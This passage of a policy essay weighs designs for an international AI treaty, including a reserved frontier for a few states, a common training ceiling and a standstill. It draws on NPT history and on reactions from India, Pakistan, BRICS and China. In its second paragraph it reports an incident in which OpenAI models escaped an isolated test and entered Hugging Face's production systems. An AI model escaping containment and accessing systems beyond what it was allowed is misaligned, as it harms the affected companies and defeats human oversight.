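A small privileged class would simplify part of the inspectors' work. If only two states may train at the frontier, inspectors need to follow large runs in detail only in those two countries. Everywhere else, they can look for any cluster large enough for frontier training. Under a common ceiling, many parties may train up to the limit, and in each of them inspectors have to distinguish a run just below it from one just above it. A standstill is harder still to verify, because each party has its own limit.

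But having fewer actors is safer only if someone restrains those that remain. The accidents that alarmed people in 2026 happened at the frontier. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) lists several, including one in July in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under a regime modelled on the NPT, which would reserve the frontier for some states and inspect only the others, inspectors would have missed that accident.

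A past date also removes the legal incentive to race, as the model of the 1967 clause showed, but not the incentive to have better AI than a rival. Under a reserved frontier, the United States and China would keep competing for that advantage, only about 8 points apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. A standstill would stop both leaders, so there is a much stronger case that it would calm the race between them.

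The best argument for a dated class is that the leading powers might agree to one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop further spread. A class that included both the United States and China could rest on a similar shared interest. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that this interest exists yet, because the major powers have no shared idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

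Timing makes this harder because the United States has a reason to wait, while China has a reason to settle early. According to Mahmood, American policymakers think the United States should extend its lead to as much as two years before it negotiates with China. At the current rate, a two-year lead is 28 points. A standstill dated after the United States reached that lead would fix China 28 points behind, compared with about 8 if it were dated today.

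Mahmood also argues that past arms control regulated power between equals, except when one side accepted a worse position because it couldn't win. Japan did this in 1922, when it accepted a smaller fleet. China might do the same, especially as Mahmood puts China's domestic production of AI computing power at about 4% of America's. But Japan gave notice twelve years later that it would leave the treaty, because its government no longer accepted that reasoning, and AI advances faster than shipbuilding.

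### The case for entrenchment

Exclusion from frontier AI would harm a state much more than exclusion from nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, and the NPT let them run reactors. Hatz notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. The same model can write commercial software and search a rival's computers for weaknesses, so drafters would struggle to write an Article IV for AI that shared the peaceful uses and withheld the rest. A state 78 points behind would be behind in industry and research as well as in military power.

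States that couldn't build such systems would have to rent them. They experienced this dependence in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two frontier models, which Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Universities and companies abroad were already using the models, as the Pakistani writer Zeeshan Ahmad notes in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026). No treaty was involved, and Washington restored access by the end of the month, but the episode showed foreign users that an American official could switch off tools they had built their work around.

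These disadvantages give capable outsiders a reason not to sign. In the earlier example, a state starts 8 points behind the leader. If it stays out of a reserved-frontier treaty and keeps pace with the leader, it is still 8 points behind after five years, but if it signs, it is 78 behind. Signing therefore leaves it 70 points further behind, which is five years of progress, and the leader accepts no restraint in return.

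A state that signs a standstill gives up the same 70 points, but the leader gives up 70 points too. That is a far better offer, and it resembles what made the NPT acceptable to countries whose neighbours were also giving up the bomb. It also makes refusal more tempting, because a state that stayed out and kept going would pass the leader after seven months and be 62 points ahead after five years. The leaders could not tolerate this for long. Finke thinks that if a state outside an agreement gained a realistic chance of building better AI than its members, this would probably count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify leaving a treaty under the law of treaties.

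So every form needs some way to bring capable states in or keep chips from those that stay out. Hatz describes proposals that rely on such a "club" of advanced states, and reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that clubs risk dividing the world into layers, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime. Under a standstill or a ceiling, the club's members could at least say that they had accepted the rule they impose. With a reserved frontier, they would be using chip controls to protect their own lead, and other governments would have little reason to help.

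Special votes can also entrench a lead, though much less. If the founders of a common-ceiling treaty decide to raise the limit by 10 points and know the date in advance, they can have a model ready to release that day. Everyone else would need about nine months to catch up at 14 points a year. The founders can also choose a date when their own companies are ready and others' are not. Advance notice to every party would remove most of this advantage.

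### Reactions from outside the lead in 2026

The question became less hypothetical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower gains in AI capability and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed him. Much of the response in India was that the country had other problems. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) said India's task was to build computing power, models and safeguards while others debated slowing down. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts told CNA that wider adoption was the more immediate concern.

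MK, writing in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, took the warnings more seriously and wanted India to support a pause. But he wrote that a pause without wider access to AI (the standstill row of the table) "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He proposed a temporary pause with independent evaluators inside the companies, agreed capability thresholds, public computing for everyone else and a fixed review date.

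Kumar sees danger both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in two countries. He argues that countries that are not in the lead must not be mere "decision-takers", and that India should help write globally accepted rules with thresholds beyond which testing and oversight become stricter. These rules would apply to models wherever they were built and would not require a class of states.

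Other Indian writers distrust the nuclear comparison because of who has used it. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, calls it "an attempt at regulatory capture as much as it was a safety argument", because it made a few American laboratories the stewards of a dangerous technology. The laboratories plausibly had that incentive, but a warning can benefit a company and still be true. Takshashila's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) complains that India is part of the chip supply chain but has no say in export policy. It also says that India does not want China to dominate AI, which makes a simple alliance of outsiders against the leaders unlikely.

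Surprisingly few Indian writers apply their country's long fight against the 1967 line directly to AI. The Pioneer's *Global AI framework* draws only the general lesson from nuclear arms that planetary risks need global rules, which a powerful few should not set alone. The clearest exception is Waslekar, who in 2025 proposed an agreement that he called "an inverse Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty" because it would privilege no state. Every country would accept the same training cap of 10²⁸ FLOP for an initial ten years, with reviews every five.

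Waslekar's principle is the one Trivedi defended in Geneva in 1967, a single rule on production for every state. But Waslekar's cap is very high. It is about 100,000 times the compute India's models used when he wrote, and about 22 times the estimate for Grok-3, the largest on Epoch's list. The leaders could keep growing for some time before the cap affected them, and until then the treaty would not change the gap between them and the rest. Waslekar set the cap high on purpose, to catch only companies seeking "unchecked dominance", but this makes the proposal a weak restraint on anything built soon.

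The Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan draws a different lesson from nuclear history. According to Civilsdaily's *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, which summarises one of his columns, he warns against another Indian "third way" and favours partnership with the United States and strong capabilities at home. India has followed some of this advice, and Mohan (2026), *India and the United States*, welcomes its entry into Pax Silica and an AI partnership signed alongside it. On this view, India should try to join the club, and its long wait for a nuclear exemption is a reason to move early.

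These arguments come from columnists and think tanks and don't establish what the Indian government would sign. Its votes are somewhat better evidence. India abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23, which concerns AI and human control of nuclear weapons. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* attributes the abstention to worry about rules that "risk codifying asymmetric obligations", particularly for nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. That is one author's interpretation, but it fits what India has said about disarmament treaties since the 1960s.

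In Pakistan, Ahmad compares American AI policy to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. He writes that Pakistan learned from decades of American sanctions that the knowledge was "leased", and he expects AI to work the same way. He objects to access that one government can revoke, so a treaty could improve matters if it made that access a right.

BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has gone further in its statements. Maiva D'Auria, reporting for the group's Brazilian presidency, writes that its 2025 statement on AI gave all countries the right to benefit from, develop and use the technology, whatever their stage of development. Reserving frontier AI for a fixed class of states would contradict the right to develop it. The declaration that BRICS leaders adopted in New Delhi in September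 2026 recognises the "immense opportunities" of AI for growth, according to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. MK notes that it contained no restraint on frontier development. In February, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration from an AI summit in the same city that supported equitably shared benefits and respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

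China is one of the two leading AI powers, but it speaks for the countries outside that group. Ahmad reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, called for "a just and equitable system" of governance, and offered developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. That is few for countries with most of the world's population. Xi's proposal at the BRICS summit to cooperate on open-source AI is worth more to them, because anyone with enough chips can run an open model without asking permission. It is still unclear what China would do if offered a place in a class of two, since it denounced the NPT before joining it as one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

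### Remedies for permanence

Drafters could soften the effects of reserving frontier development for a few states in several ways. Suppose a treaty opens in July 2027 and lets the United States and China, which qualified by 1 January 2027, keep developing while all other parties stop. Suppose also that one of the parties that stop starts 8 points behind. (Probably no third state is that close, unless Google DeepMind counts as British, but using the same starting gap makes the remedies easy to compare.) The table shows that party's position in July 2032 under each remedy.

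| Change to the treaty | Gap after five years | Main cost in stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 points | Capable states have a reason to stay out |
| A new cut-off date every five years | 78 for a party that obeyed, 8 for a state that stayed out and kept pace | Rewards development outside the treaty |
| Standing criterion, met after two years | 36 | More states at the frontier |
| Duties that halve the founders' pace | 43 | Founders may refuse to join, or leave |
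| Access to the founders' models after one year | 78 in what it can build, 14 in what it can use | Dangerous abilities spread |
| Expiry after five years | 78 on the last day | Preparation for a race when the limits end |

Periodic re-dating would probably work worst, though it sounds fair. If the treaty moved its cut-off date forward to 2032, a state would need a frontier model by then to qualify, but parties outside the class could not lawfully train one. The only new members would be states that had cheated or had never signed, and governments would learn from each later revision that these were the ways to join. Basis Point Insight's *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* already argues that other countries must have capable models of their own before they can intervene between the United States and China, and re-dating would make that advice correct.

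A standing criterion avoids this if it tests conduct instead of capability. The treaty could admit any party that had kept to its limits for two years, let inspectors into its data centres, and shown that it could protect a model from theft. The outsider in the example would fall 36 points behind before it qualified, and would then keep pace with the founders. This would make the class larger, however, with more rivalries to manage. Someone would also have to judge the applicants, and the record of the Antarctic Treaty suggests that founders with a veto would block applicants for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

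Heavier duties on the founders would bring the treaty closer to the "acceptable balance" that the General Assembly asked for in 1965. Duties that slowed the founders to 7 points a year would cut the gap to 43. To avoid the fate of Article VI, the treaty would have to say what the founders must do and by when, and suspend their privileges if they missed the deadline. Some possible duties already appear in a White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits at AI companies. According to Mahmood, however, nothing in the accord legally compels the signatories to act. Binding versions of these measures would help outsiders most, but the founders would have the most reason to resist them. The US Senate's reaction to the climate convention's unequal burdens suggests that they might.

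Guaranteed access helps the excluded state most while weakening the founders' position least. If the founders had to supply every compliant party with any model within a year of finishing it, the models the excluded state could use would never trail theirs by more than 14 points, however far behind it fell in what it could build. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, similarly combines wide sharing of AI's benefits with limits on supplies to states that stay out. There is demand for such an arrangement. According to ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, India was in talks with Anthropic over access to Mythos while the White House had reportedly blocked the company from extending access further.

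A duty to supply models would also have overridden the security and proliferation concerns that led American officials to restrict Mythos. Exceptions for dangerous models would be sensible, but the founders would decide which models were dangerous, so access would again be revocable, as Ahmad complained. The founders could make their promise more credible by giving each party a copy of the parameters to run at home, but they could never take that copy back, even from a government that later broke the treaty. Access would also do little for a country that feared one of the founders. India, for example, would still rely on China's rivals to keep it supplied during a crisis with China.

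Countries can partly reduce their dependence on foreign AI by building their own models. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. India recently unveiled its first government-backed foundation models, Chariot-1 (Lan, 2026, *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*). Building such models would be much less useful if a treaty reserved frontier AI for a fixed class of states and froze everyone else's models at their first version. Countries outside the class would therefore benefit more from having both access to foreign models and permission to improve their own than from having either alone.

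Indian commentators and researchers on AI treaties come closest to agreeing on an expiry date as the remedy. MK wants a fixed review date and Waslekar a ten-year term. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. He would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances and suggests four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members have time to respond to a newcomer. He also warns that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to start lobbying.

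Expiry would also come too late to undo the effects of a reserved frontier. The outsider could resume development in July 2032, but it would be 78 points behind. If it then advanced at the leader's pace, the gap would stay the same, and at twice that pace it would need more than five and a half years to catch up. After a five-year standstill, it would be 8 points behind, the same gap as at the start.
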